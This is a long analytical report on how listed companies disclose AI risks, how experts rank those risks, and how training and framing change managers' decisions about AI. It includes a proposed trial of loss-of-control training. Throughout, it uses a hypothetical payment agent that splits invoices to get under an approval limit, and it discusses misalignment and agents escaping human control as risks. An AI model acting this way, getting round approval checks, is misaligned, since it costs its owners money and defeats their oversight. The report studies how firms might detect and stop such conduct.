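Seventy-one of the top 100 companies reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk, but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported measures without saying what risk they addressed. The researchers had no access to internal risk registers, where a finance director would be most likely to record a problem with a payment agent.

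The study covers only listed companies, which excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It also leaves out documents about individual AI models, where developers often discuss misbehaviour. Both choices lead the study to understate how much developers discuss misalignment, but they affect its findings about deployers much less.

The documents are also older than the study's date suggests. The researchers collected nearly all of them in January and February 2026, but companies had published 92% of them by the end of 2025. In June the researchers invited corrections from the 178 companies whose email addresses they had found, and 16 replied. A company that started using agents in the spring would probably not have written about them in these documents. The documents also could not reflect the AI industry's September 2026 warnings, which, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of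 AI to humanity* (2026), revived debate over whether advanced models could escape human control.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design, and the MIT group's funders include some of the companies it studied. The researchers say no funder influenced the results, and they have published the data.

### How specialists rank the same risks

Judging whether companies name the right risks requires a ranking that doesn't come from companies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) produced one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. MIT Sloan summarised this survey for managers.

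A panel of 272 experts from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and again assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

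The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, and misalignment had about 17%. With pragmatic efforts, the estimates for these two risks fell to 12% and 9%.

The percentages may be too high. The panellists specialised in AI risk and some had put themselves forward, so they may worry about it more than other AI experts do. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Their ranking of the risks is probably more reliable, and a comparison with companies depends on the ranking.

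Saeri and colleagues compared experts' estimate of each risk's chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm with the share of the top 100 that acknowledged it, and found no correlation. Spearman's rho, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.54 to 0.28. The interval is wide because they compared only 23 risks (they left out AI welfare, which had confused the experts). The true relationship could be moderately negative or weakly positive, but companies clearly aren't following the experts' ranking closely.

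None of the top 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralisation. The experts considered both among the most severe risks, but few deployers could do much about either, so this part of the mismatch is easy to excuse.

Companies' silence about misalignment is harder to justify by severity. The experts put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm at 39.3% for misalignment and 39.4% for discrimination, yet about twenty times as many companies acknowledged discrimination. These answers suggest that companies write about one of two risks that specialists consider roughly equal, rather than worrying about a minor risk and ignoring a grave one. However, the measure combines severe and catastrophic harm, so it could hide a difference in the very worst outcomes.

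Companies do seem more likely to acknowledge the risks they are more exposed to. The experts also rated each industry's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and with each extra point, a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.8). For example, two-thirds of companies in industries extremely vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity acknowledged it, compared with 17% in moderately vulnerable industries. Information companies may explain some of this pattern, because the experts considered them extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk and they also publish the most about AI risk. Even in industries extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies did not acknowledge it 77% of the time.

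The most useful ratings for deployers show who experts think is responsible for dealing with each risk. Deployers' highest score was 4.7 out of 5, for multi-agent risks, and they scored 4.3 for both discrimination and loss of privacy. Only one of the 96 deployers, IBM, acknowledged multi-agent risks, although any company whose agent deals with its suppliers' agents could face them. Deployers scored 3.8 for misalignment, one of their lowest scores, while developers of general-purpose AI scored 4.9. A deployer that never mentions misalignment can reasonably reply that experts hold developers more responsible for it, but it can't use that defence for ignoring multi-agent risks.

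### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report called a 10-K, which includes a section on the risks they face. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues studied these reports in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which Saeri and colleagues cite. The study found that companies were increasingly disclosing AI risks and wrote mainly about legal and competitive concerns.

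The filings that Saeri and colleagues quote fit this description:

- PepsiCo expects AI to help attackers write new malware.
- Blackstone fears that someone will type confidential information into an AI tool and that competitors will end up with access to it.
- Disney is unsure whether copyright will protect work made with generative AI.
- Hilton warns that AI may produce content that looks correct but isn't.
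- JPMorgan Chase expects criminals to use AI to create convincing false identities.

Nearly all of these risks are ways for the company to lose money, secrets or a lawsuit. Even privacy can mean something different here than in an ethics class, since Blackstone's concern covers the firm's own secrets as well as personal data. A researcher who counts both as "privacy" would overestimate how much companies and business schools agree.

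Companies use 10-Ks to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares, so one would expect this focus. It also fits Michael Power's account of reputational risk. Even so, an advisory committee to the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes companies' AI disclosures as "uneven and inconsistent".

### What executives choose in surveys

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* draws on answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, collected in May and June 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. Not all respondents were executives, and 28% of those who used AI in their own jobs were mid-level managers or staff without management duties.

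The survey asked respondents which of 15 AI risks their organisation was working to mitigate. This is a stricter test than asking whether a risk is relevant, because an executive who worries about a risk the company ignores should leave it unticked. McKinsey reports the answers separately for "high performers" and for everyone else. High performers are the 92 respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and described its value as significant. No more than 56% of either group chose any one risk.

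High performers were much more likely than others to be working on technical vulnerabilities that attackers exploit with AI, and on unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. They were also more than three times as likely to use agents on a large scale in most parts of the business. The most likely explanation is that companies notice the risks of agents once they depend on them, whatever their managers learned beforehand. But 92 people is a small group, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and respondents judged for themselves how much AI had contributed to profits.

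McKinsey reports that respondents to its separate survey on AI trust cited inaccuracy and cybersecurity more often than any other risks. McKinsey sells advice on AI, which is a reason to check this result against other surveys. The World Economic Forum asked about changes in cyber risk for its 2026 cybersecurity report, and the bank MUFG (2026) reproduces the question. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2026 survey by KPMG, which also sells advice on AI. The Conference Board's *Survey* (2026) asked chief executives about threats to their business in general.

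| Survey | Respondents | What it asked | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels, 97 countries | Which AI risks the organisation is working to mitigate | 15 risks, or "don't know" | No risk above 56%; high performers stand out on vulnerabilities and unauthorised action |
| World Economic Forum, in MUFG | Participants in a cybersecurity survey | Whether each cyber risk rose, fell or stayed the same in the past year | A list of cyber risks | 87% said the risk from AI vulnerabilities rose |
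| KPMG, in Cybersecurity Dive | Organisations, most of them using or testing agents | Their most serious problems | Included cybersecurity and employee misuse | 44% named cybersecurity and employee misuse |
| The Conference Board | Chief executives worldwide | The top geopolitical threat for 2026 | Included cyberattacks, uncertainty and war | 47% named cyberattacks |

Cybersecurity ranks high in all of these surveys, but their design weakens the evidence for its lead. The World Economic Forum offered only cyber risks as answers, so respondents could not choose bias or inaccuracy. It also asked how risks had changed, so an executive who considers AI vulnerabilities a small but growing problem would report an increase. KPMG's figure combines cybersecurity with misuse by employees, which could range from stealing data to pasting a contract into a chatbot.

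Chief executives ranked cyberattacks above war in response to a Conference Board question that wasn't about AI. Some of those who choose cybersecurity in an AI survey are therefore probably reporting a worry they already had, which need not have come from a course on AI risk.

The evidence that inaccuracy is a leading concern comes only from McKinsey. The finding is still plausible, because anyone who uses a chatbot at work will eventually notice a mistake, while few managers see the data that would show whether a hiring tool discriminates.

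### Asking chief executives about catastrophe

A poll at the Yale CEO Summit in June 2023 came close to asking about severe loss of control. According to Fortune (2023), 8% of the 119 chief executives polled said AI could destroy humanity within five years, and another 34% said within ten. The other 58% said this could never happen and they were "not worried". The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. In an interview for Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Yale professor whose institute held the event, called the findings "pretty dark and alarming".

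The poll is much less informative than its headlines suggest. None of the reported answers clearly fits someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible in thirty years, or possible but too unlikely to worry about. The question also leaves open how AI might destroy humanity, so the 42% would include an executive who was thinking of terrorists with an AI-designed virus, which is misuse by people rather than loss of control.

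News outlets give nearly opposite accounts of the answers to a second question. Chief Executive reports that 42% thought AI could have catastrophic implications, while Futurism reports that 42% thought the danger was overblown. The respondents were guests at an invitation-only event more than three years ago, when few companies had AI agents they could lose control of.

Still, the poll suggests that company documents may omit risks that executives privately take seriously. Walmart and Coca-Cola are both in MIT's sample, and neither acknowledged misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside the poll knows how their chief executives answered. But if even a quarter of chief executives privately thought that AI might destroy humanity, many of them would be running companies whose reports don't mention it. Better training wouldn't necessarily change those reports, because these executives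 would already know about the risk and would have decided that it didn't belong in an annual report.

In the same poll, 87% disagreed that AI's potential had been overstated. Some of the executives who feared the worst must therefore also have had high expectations for AI, so fear alone doesn't reliably predict how cautiously a company will use it.

### Why documents and surveys disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found that overreliance ranked 20th when experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields, but eighth when the whole panel chose the three areas that concerned them most. Since specialists' rankings can move that far within a single study, a difference of a few places between an annual report and a survey may not mean much.

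The purpose of the documents explains more. Many are codes of ethics and statements of AI principles, in which a company sets out how it intends to treat people, so discrimination is an obvious risk to include. L'Oréal's code of ethics, for example, describes a tool that identifies a customer's skin concerns and recommends products. The tool works less well on some skin tones, so the brand planned to offer it only to certain customers, and L'Oréal asks in the code whether this would be fair. Inaccuracy fits less comfortably in these documents because admitting that a chatbot is often wrong suggests that the company should fix it, whereas promising to be fair makes the company sound responsible.

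Cybersecurity appears in both the documents and the surveys, and the law probably helps explain why. American listed companies must publicly describe how they manage cybersecurity risk, so they already employ people to write about it and can easily add a sentence on AI. No comparable rule makes them describe how they supervise their AI agents.

Answering a survey is also much easier than publishing a document. Executives tick a box in a few seconds, usually anonymously, and the list of options reminds them of risks they might not have thought of. A company that publishes a statement has to think of the risk itself, get its lawyers to approve the wording and accept that customers and journalists may quote it. Saeri and colleagues note that companies which disclose AI risks gain little credit and may attract criticism, because most of their competitors say nothing. Documents are therefore likely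 to be less candid about embarrassing risks, such as an agent that its owner can't reliably stop, than survey answers are.

"Bias, privacy and intellectual property" thus describes what companies publish fairly well, though it leaves out attacks and fraud. It poorly describes what executives say in surveys, where cybersecurity is consistently prominent and inaccuracy ranks first in McKinsey's results. Critics have a stronger case about what is missing, because deployers hardly ever mention misalignment in public and surveys of AI risk rarely ask about severe loss of control. Respondents do choose loss of control within a firm when a survey offers it as an answer, especially at companies that use agents heavily.

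The people who write company documents probably also differ from those who answer surveys. Privacy, legal and compliance staff likely draft much of what a company publishes about AI, and they are the most likely to hold a certification such as the AIGP. General managers answer more of the surveys. If professional training shapes which risks companies name, its influence should be easier to find in the documents, and the conventional list does fit the documents better. But the same pattern would appear if those staff wrote about bias and privacy because the law and their job descriptions required it.

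## Whether training and framing change managers' decisions

Privacy courses and company documents cover much the same AI risks. The courses could be influencing companies, but the law could just as easily be shaping both. Experiments can help separate these explanations. When researchers randomly assign managers to see different material, the groups should be alike in other respects, so any difference in their decisions probably comes from the material. Four experiments have tested managers this way, using texts about regulation, essays about biased algorithms, videos about job losses, and documents attributed to an AI "employee".

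### Telling managers about the law

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, studied what managers do when told about AI regulation. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) give more detail in an earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 American managers at health care, retail and transport businesses with at least 50 employees.

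Everyone began with a paragraph about companies that were already profiting from AI. The control group then read that managers would need to think about strategy, biased data, safety, privacy and whether they could explain what an algorithm does. Each of the other groups instead read about one kind of law:

- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress that would have made firms report how their AI affects safety, accuracy, bias and privacy
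- The plans of the industry's own regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care
- Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights, which already applied to AI
- California's new privacy act, due to take effect in January 2020

The control text also mentioned bias and privacy, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of adding the law to a conventional list of AI risks, which is roughly what a compliance course does.

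On average, managers said they would use AI in 3.4 business processes the following year. Reading about the bill lowered that number by 0.55, or about 16%. Reading about existing law lowered it at least as much, which is more surprising because those laws already applied to everyone in the survey. Presumably many managers hadn't known or been thinking about them. The texts about industry regulators had no significant effect on adoption, and the text about California's act had a significant effect only after the researchers adjusted for the managers' backgrounds and their companies' current use of AI.

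All four texts made managers rate safety and accidents as more important. The effects on other concerns only partly matched what the texts mentioned. The text about California's privacy act raised concern about privacy, but so did the text about negligence and civil rights, which doesn't mention privacy. The text about the bill mentions bias and discrimination, yet only the texts about industry regulators significantly raised concern about them. This suggests that the link between what courses mention and what managers worry about is less simple than critics of managers' training tend to assume.

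Managers also divided up a hypothetical AI budget. Those who read about the bill gave 3 percentage points more to developing an AI strategy, which received about 15% of the budget on average across the sample. They took most of the increase from training employees to use AI and from buying software. A wholesaler that reacted this way would have a better strategy document, but its clerk would know less about the payment agent. Information about regulation also made managers want to hire more managers.

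These results come from a survey that took managers about seven minutes. It measured at least 22 outcomes for each of four texts, which makes at least 88 comparisons, and about four of those would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The drop in adoption is more convincing than the smaller findings because two different texts produced it, but it is a drop in planned adoption. In a summary for Brookings, the researchers say their findings are about intent, not actual behaviour.

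The results also do not separate the effect of law from that of training. The bill had not passed and the existing laws had not changed, so these managers were responding to a paragraph that told them about the law.

### Arguing that bias is inescapable

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested arguments rather than legal facts. In January 2020 they gave about 500 Americans with management experience two business cases, in random order. In one, a technology company was considering software to score job applicants, and 71% of the people the software recommended for technical roles were men. In the other, a bank was considering software that charged Black and Latino business owners slightly higher interest than white ones.

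Between the cases, a third of the managers read a *Fortune* essay describing bias in AI as a product of society that nobody could fully remove. Another third read a *Harvard Business Review* essay arguing that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace, and the rest read nothing.

The *Fortune* essay lowered managers' recommendations of the software by 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). If answers follow a bell curve, about 61% of the essay's readers recommended the software less strongly than the average manager who read nothing, compared with 50% if the essay had no effect.

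When managers had to choose between adopting the software and rejecting it, those who had read the *Fortune* essay did not differ significantly from those who had read nothing. They did differ from readers of the *Harvard Business Review* essay, who became more willing to adopt it. The pessimistic essay made managers less enthusiastic, but there is little evidence that it changed their decision. The claim in the paper's abstract that such arguments lead managers to abandon AI is stronger than this result supports.

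In both cases, the existing human process had larger disparities than the software. The researchers showed this comparison to a random third of the managers, let another third click to see it, and didn't mention it to the rest. Managers who saw it recommended the software 0.65 standard deviations more than those who didn't, over twice the effect of the *Fortune* essay. For the wholesaler, the equivalent figure would be a count of the wrong payments its clerks made before it deployed the agent.

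The *Fortune* essay also made managers somewhat more likely to expect lawsuits or bad publicity, although this effect was marginally significant. If the effect is real, managers were partly reacting to the risk of blame, as Michael Power would expect.

A second study, also with about 500 people, replaced the essays with an expert's report on the software. Managers who read a favourable report recommended the software more strongly than those who read a critical one, by 1.1 standard deviations. The gap between readers of the two essays in the first study was less than half as large. Nobody compared reports and essays directly, but the difference suggests that an auditor's opinion of one system could influence managers more than a general lecture on AI ethics.

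Some managers received a version of the report that repeated its points in mathematical notation and came from a physicist instead of a sociologist. When managers had to decide for or against the software, these changes made a critical report hurt the software's chances more, but they didn't significantly increase the effect of a favourable report.

### Warning managers about job losses

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the four experiments in late November 2025, reported in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. They recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee, and showed each person one of three videos, about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI makes workers more productive, another covered evidence that it displaces them, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

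The video about job losses lowered managers' intention to adopt AI, and to argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average. Managers who saw the video also rated AI as less beneficial and riskier, and these two changes in belief account about equally for the drop in intention.

The same video lowered managers' planned staff numbers by 0.2 standard deviations, mostly in the United States. Managers planned both to use less AI and to employ fewer people, although one might expect a warning about job losses to make them either protect their staff or replace them faster. The video didn't change their willingness to argue for hiring or against layoffs.

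The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the results rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most managers had probably heard its message before. More than 70% already felt positive about AI, while only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers. The video did raise willingness to argue for AI by around 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams rarely used it.

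If new information has the largest effects, a lesson on loss of control might have a large effect, since few courses cover it, but the effect might be the wrong one. The managers in this experiment reacted to bad news by pulling back from AI in general, and the survey didn't ask whether they would supervise it differently. A finance director who learned about runaway agents could cancel the payment agent, cap its spending or do nothing, and a measure of adoption would detect only the cancellation.

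The managers answered straight after the video, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last until the next budget meeting. Some may also have guessed which answers the researchers expected. Such guessing would have exaggerated the effect of the job-loss video, but it doesn't easily explain why the productivity video had no effect.

### Calling an AI agent an employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what managers do. It examined whether managers check an AI system's work less carefully when their company calls the system an employee. Three of the researchers work at BCG's research institute. Their example is an agent called Heath Ledger, which handles a company's invoices, has a job title and gets monthly performance reviews. It needs a human's approval before it can pay, as the wholesaler's agent does for larger bills.

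The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of them took part in the experiment, and 813 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to look for errors in up to five documents, which were budgets for finance managers and job descriptions for human resources managers.

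The documents were identical for everyone in the same field. A third of the managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, a third that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had. The researchers then scored each manager's accuracy from 0 to 1, where 1 means the manager found every error and flagged nothing correct.

In the full sample, the labels had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they had used an AI tool scored 0.48 on average, and those who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts scored almost the same. All the groups missed a lot, which should worry any company that relies mainly on a person to check AI output.

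The researchers did find effects among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on a chart:

| Outcome | Told an AI tool drafted it | Change when told ALEX-3 drafted it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.44 | Down 0.07 (about 16%) |
| Asked for another review, at a possible cost | 50% | Up 22 percentage points |
| Share of responsibility assigned to self | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Share assigned to the AI system | 19% | Up 8 points |

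These managers' accuracy didn't fall by a comparable amount when they thought a human employee had written the documents, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result.

The average effect can be close to zero even if this subgroup's effect is real. In organisations without AI agents on their organisation chart, the ALEX-3 label raised accuracy by 0.015, which could easily be chance. Weighting the two groups by their share of the survey gives 0.23 × (−0.069) + 0.77 × 0.015, or about −0.004, which is the average effect the researchers report. But almost any sample with an average effect near zero will contain some groups with positive effects and others with negative ones. The researchers had a reason to look at this group first, since the idea of an AI employee should be more believable where one exists. Even so, the group has fewer than 200 people (23% of 813), or about 60 for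 each label.

Companies also chose for themselves whether to put agents on a chart. Those that did were larger, more enthusiastic about AI and more often in technology or finance. The researchers found that none of these differences reproduced the pattern, but they couldn't rule out every other difference between the companies.

The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use, which might matter. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers could reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a colleague with a track record. The human Alex had also been there for six months, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

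The increase in requests for another review is also ambiguous. Managers in the experiment were paid for requesting a review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised for requesting one if they had found more. Some of those who did worse may have realised it and been right to ask. In an interview with HCAMag, Wiles instead describes managers as "kicking it down the road".

The shift in responsibility fits what managers told the researchers. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes an organisation with an agent called Kevin, where people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) makes the apparently opposite claim that pairing an employee with AI leads people to hold the employee more responsible. Both could be true if managers blame the agent while everyone else blames the manager.

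The figures above come from the March 2026 draft, which the researchers marked as preliminary. They published a later version in July, with "Delegation and Oversight" in its subtitle, and HCAMag's account of it gives the same 16% drop in the same subgroup. But the consultancy Korn Ferry says in *The New Excuse* that managers are 16% worse at spotting agents' mistakes, without limiting the claim to that subgroup. In a summary for BCG's institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list the harmful effects without mentioning that the full sample showed none. Managers who learn about the experiment from consultants may therefore draw a firmer conclusion than the data support.

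### What managers do after years of training

All four experiments used material that managers could finish in a few minutes. Two studies from outside AI look at people with years of professional training and at what their organisations actually did.

Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, compared companies in the United States and Denmark whose chief executives did or didn't have a business degree. Within five years of appointing a business graduate, American companies paid wages 6% lower than they otherwise would have, and the share of income going to workers fell by 5 percentage points. In Denmark, wages were about 3% lower and the workers' share fell by about 3 percentage points. The companies didn't grow faster in output, investment or employment, so the owners' larger share didn't come from better management in any obvious sense.

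A board that wants to cut wages might hire a business graduate to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues address this problem in several ways. They show that the companies weren't already on a different path before the appointment. They also look at cases where the previous manager retired or died, because the company didn't time those changes to cut wages, though it still chose the successor. A supplement to their paper uses hiring trends, on the idea that business graduates become popular at different times among companies of different regions, industries and sizes. Appointments that follow these trends depend less on one company's plans, though similar companies may also face similar pressure on wages.

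None of this shows that the degree caused the behaviour, since people who care less about sharing profits with workers might be more likely to study business. In the 2022 version, Acemoglu and colleagues address this with Danish data on role models, who influence what students choose to study. If a role model leads some students to study business for reasons unrelated to the students' values, a later difference in how those students treat workers probably comes from the education. They conclude that the education does change how managers treat workers. The method fails if role models also pass on their own attitudes about workers and profits.

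This study is the best evidence here that management education can change conduct, but its finding may not apply to AI risk. It compares a business degree with other degrees, and a degree brings classmates, first jobs and a general view of what companies are for. Adding or removing a session on AI would be a far smaller change. Chief executives also have considerable power over wages, whereas a new graduate may have no say over which permissions an AI agent gets.

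In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin studied professional risk managers. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tightened the rules on companies, and many banks appointed chief risk officers. The banks' holdings of new and untested financial derivatives then rose sharply. According to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), the study covered the 157 largest American banks and found that those with a chief risk officer were more exposed to the riskiest of these products.

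The researchers suggest two reasons. The first is professional outlook. Edelman found that compliance experts usually exaggerate legal threats, but *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), UC Irvine's abstract of a talk by Dobbin, describes chief risk officers as "trained to maximize risk-adjusted returns". They saw unused room for risk as a waste, a view Pernell sums up in an American Sociological Association release as "this margin for error didn't serve shareholders". The second is moral licensing, the tendency to behave less carefully after doing something responsible. Once a bank had a risk officer, its other managers may have felt free to take more risks.

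This evidence is weaker than the evidence on wages, because banks chose whether to appoint a risk officer. A bank that planned to buy more derivatives had a good reason to hire someone who understood them. Even if the appointments did increase risk, the implications for AI depend on why. If the risk officers' professional outlook was the cause, companies should care about what their AI governance staff learned. But if the cause was moral licensing, sending a manager on even an excellent course could make everyone else less careful.

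Banks also made money from derivatives until the financial crisis, and the wholesaler's agent would also look successful while it was splitting invoices. The analogy is weaker in another way, because the risk officers knew what the banks were buying and approved of it, while a manager who loses control of an agent typically doesn't know what it is doing.

### Short messages, long training and real decisions

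The six studies fall on either side of a gap:

| Study | What managers received | Duration | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuéllar and colleagues | A text about AI law | A paragraph | Planned use of AI and planned budgets |
| Cowgill and colleagues | An essay or an expert's report | Minutes | Recommendations in invented cases |
| Merritt and colleagues | A video about AI's effects | About two minutes | Intentions to use AI and hire staff |
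| Wiles and colleagues | A label for whoever drafted a document | A paragraph | Errors found, requests for review, views on responsibility |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | A business degree | Years | Wages and the workers' share of income |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | A career in financial risk | Years | Banks' use of derivatives |

Every study of AI used a short message, and neither study of long training was about AI. Managers probably forget most of a two-minute video within weeks, so the experiments may overstate the effect of a single lecture. They may also understate the effect of a certification, because a course can repeat its message, test people on it and give them colleagues who think the same way.

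The experiment by Wiles and colleagues illustrates the gap between intentions and conduct. Among managers who thought they had used an AI tool, 98% wanted another review of their work when asking for one was free. When asking could cost them money, only 45% did so. Most surveys about AI risk resemble the free question, because respondents who say the company should be more careful don't have to pay for the extra care.

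The same experiment suggests that managers' behavior can change without a change in their opinions. The ALEX-3 label had no meaningful effect on how much authority managers wanted to give AI. This was true even at companies with AI agents on their org charts, where the label seems to have made managers worse at finding errors. If that subgroup result holds up, a company would not have found the problem by surveying its managers' attitudes.

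These studies support some of the causal links between managers' training and company spending better than others. Brief information can change what managers say they will do about AI, and a business education probably changes how executives treat their workers. Neither finding shows that teaching managers about bias and privacy makes companies neglect other risks. That would require evidence that managers who spend an hour on privacy give less attention to something else, which none of these experiments looked for.

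### A trial of teaching loss of control

None of the four experiments taught managers about loss of control. Wiles and colleagues came closest by measuring how well managers check an AI system's work, but they varied only who had supposedly done that work. A better test would recruit people who already approve AI agents' work, such as finance staff at companies like the wholesaler.

The trial would need two courses of equal length, perhaps four hours. Both would spend three hours on bias, privacy, security and inaccuracy. In the last hour, one would cover intellectual property and the other would cover loss of control within the firm, including how an AI agent can get around a limit, how to halt it and how to undo its actions. Any difference between the groups would then come from the topic. If the researchers compared the loss-of-control course with no course, they couldn't tell whether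 the topic mattered or whether any four hours of AI training would have had the same effect.

The researchers would assign whole companies to one course or the other, because a manager who had just learned about split invoices would probably mention them to colleagues.

Three months later, each manager would supervise a simulated payment run, which the researchers would introduce as a trial of new software and explain afterwards. In some runs the agent would behave properly, and in others it would split bills to avoid the approval limit. The researchers would record:

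- whether the manager noticed the split bills
- how long the manager took to halt the agent
- how much of the money the manager recovered
- how often the manager halted an agent that was doing nothing wrong

False alarms matter because a course that only frightened managers would also lead them to halt more agents. For the same reason, the researchers should ask how much the managers plan to use AI, in case the course causes the sort of retreat that Merritt and colleagues found. They should also visit the companies after six months to see whether anyone has capped payments, restricted the agent's login or rehearsed a shutdown.

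Such a trial would be large but manageable. Suppose that 30% of managers notice the split bills after the ordinary course, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of managers each course needs is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

Managers at the same company tend to resemble one another, so five from one company provide less information than five from different ones. If the correlation between colleagues is 0.1, the number needed for each course rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4, to about 223. Wiles and colleagues kept 68% of their participants from the first session to the second. At the same dropout rate, each course would need to start with about 330 managers, or five from each of 66 companies.

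That would be enough to study managers but barely enough to study companies. With 66 companies taking each course, the trial could reliably detect only a large change in company practice, such as the share of companies that cap their agents' payments rising from 30% to about 53%. A consultancy or certification body with thousands of clients could run a larger trial, but it would be testing its own product, so someone else should analyse the results.

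When researchers can't assign training at random, they can sometimes use a legal threshold instead. The Dodd–Frank Act, for example, required publicly traded American bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* treats this as a natural experiment, because the law rather than each bank decided who had to comply. A law that required AI training only at companies above a certain size would allow the same kind of comparison. The EU's AI literacy requirement is much less useful because it applies to nearly every company that uses AI, which leaves few companies for comparison.

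## What deploying firms do about the risks

Of the world's 100 largest listed companies, 71 report some measure to reduce AI risk, but a published policy doesn't show whether anyone could stop a misbehaving agent. More detailed surveys of the people who govern, audit and secure AI systems mostly find that companies have set up committees and written policies faster than they have put controls on their agents. Many of these surveys come from firms that sell such controls, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

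### McKinsey's survey of AI trust

For its second AI trust survey, McKinsey questioned people from about 500 organisations who were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in these areas. McKinsey has an interest in the results because it sells responsible AI services. In its report on the first survey, it wrote that it expected new tools and services to speed up spending on responsible AI.

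The average maturity score rose from 2.0 in the first survey to 2.3. Level 3 means having all the necessary practices in place, and only about a third of organisations reached it in strategy, governance or the new dimension for agents.

The new dimension probably lowered the average, just as it lowered the wholesaler's, so the real improvement may be larger than 0.3. But the first survey covered more than 750 leaders in jobs ranging from engineering to law, so part of the change could come from asking different people.

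Respondents most often called inaccuracy (74%) and cybersecurity (72%) highly relevant risks. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the main obstacle to using agents on a large scale, well ahead of regulation and technical limits. Some companies are presumably limiting the risk from agents by using fewer of them, which wouldn't appear in any list of controls.

For almost every risk, more organisations called it relevant than were acting on it. The gap was especially wide for intellectual property and personal privacy, two of the three risks that managers' training supposedly emphasises at the expense of loss of control. Managers can therefore name a risk without their company addressing it. A deployer may be able to do little about copyright beyond negotiating its contract, because the developer chose the training data. Inaction on privacy is harder to excuse, although some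 respondents may not have counted older data protection procedures as work on AI.

Bias, the third of those risks, doesn't get much more attention, at least in Australia. Nearly 250 organisations completed an online self-assessment that the research firm Fifth Quadrant built with sponsorship from the government's National AI Centre. The firm's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that 36% of them used tools to reduce bias and 32% reviewed their data and algorithms for it. Fairness scored lowest of the assessment's five areas, averaging 7 points out of 20, while the others scored 9 or 10.

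McKinsey also reports that companies have lost confidence in how they respond to AI incidents, but the evidence is thin. About 8% of the organisations, or roughly 40, had experienced an incident. Almost 60% of those, or about two dozen, described their response as satisfactory or worse, so the evidence for lost confidence includes respondents who were satisfied.

### Training gaps and named owners

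Nearly 60% of McKinsey's respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI, up from 51% in the first survey. This is weak evidence that more training would improve companies' practices, because respondents were explaining why their own organisations had fallen short, and it is easier to blame untrained colleagues than a bad plan. The answer also doesn't show who lacks knowledge of what. One respondent could mean that engineers don't know how to log an agent's actions, and another that sales staff haven't read the AI policy.

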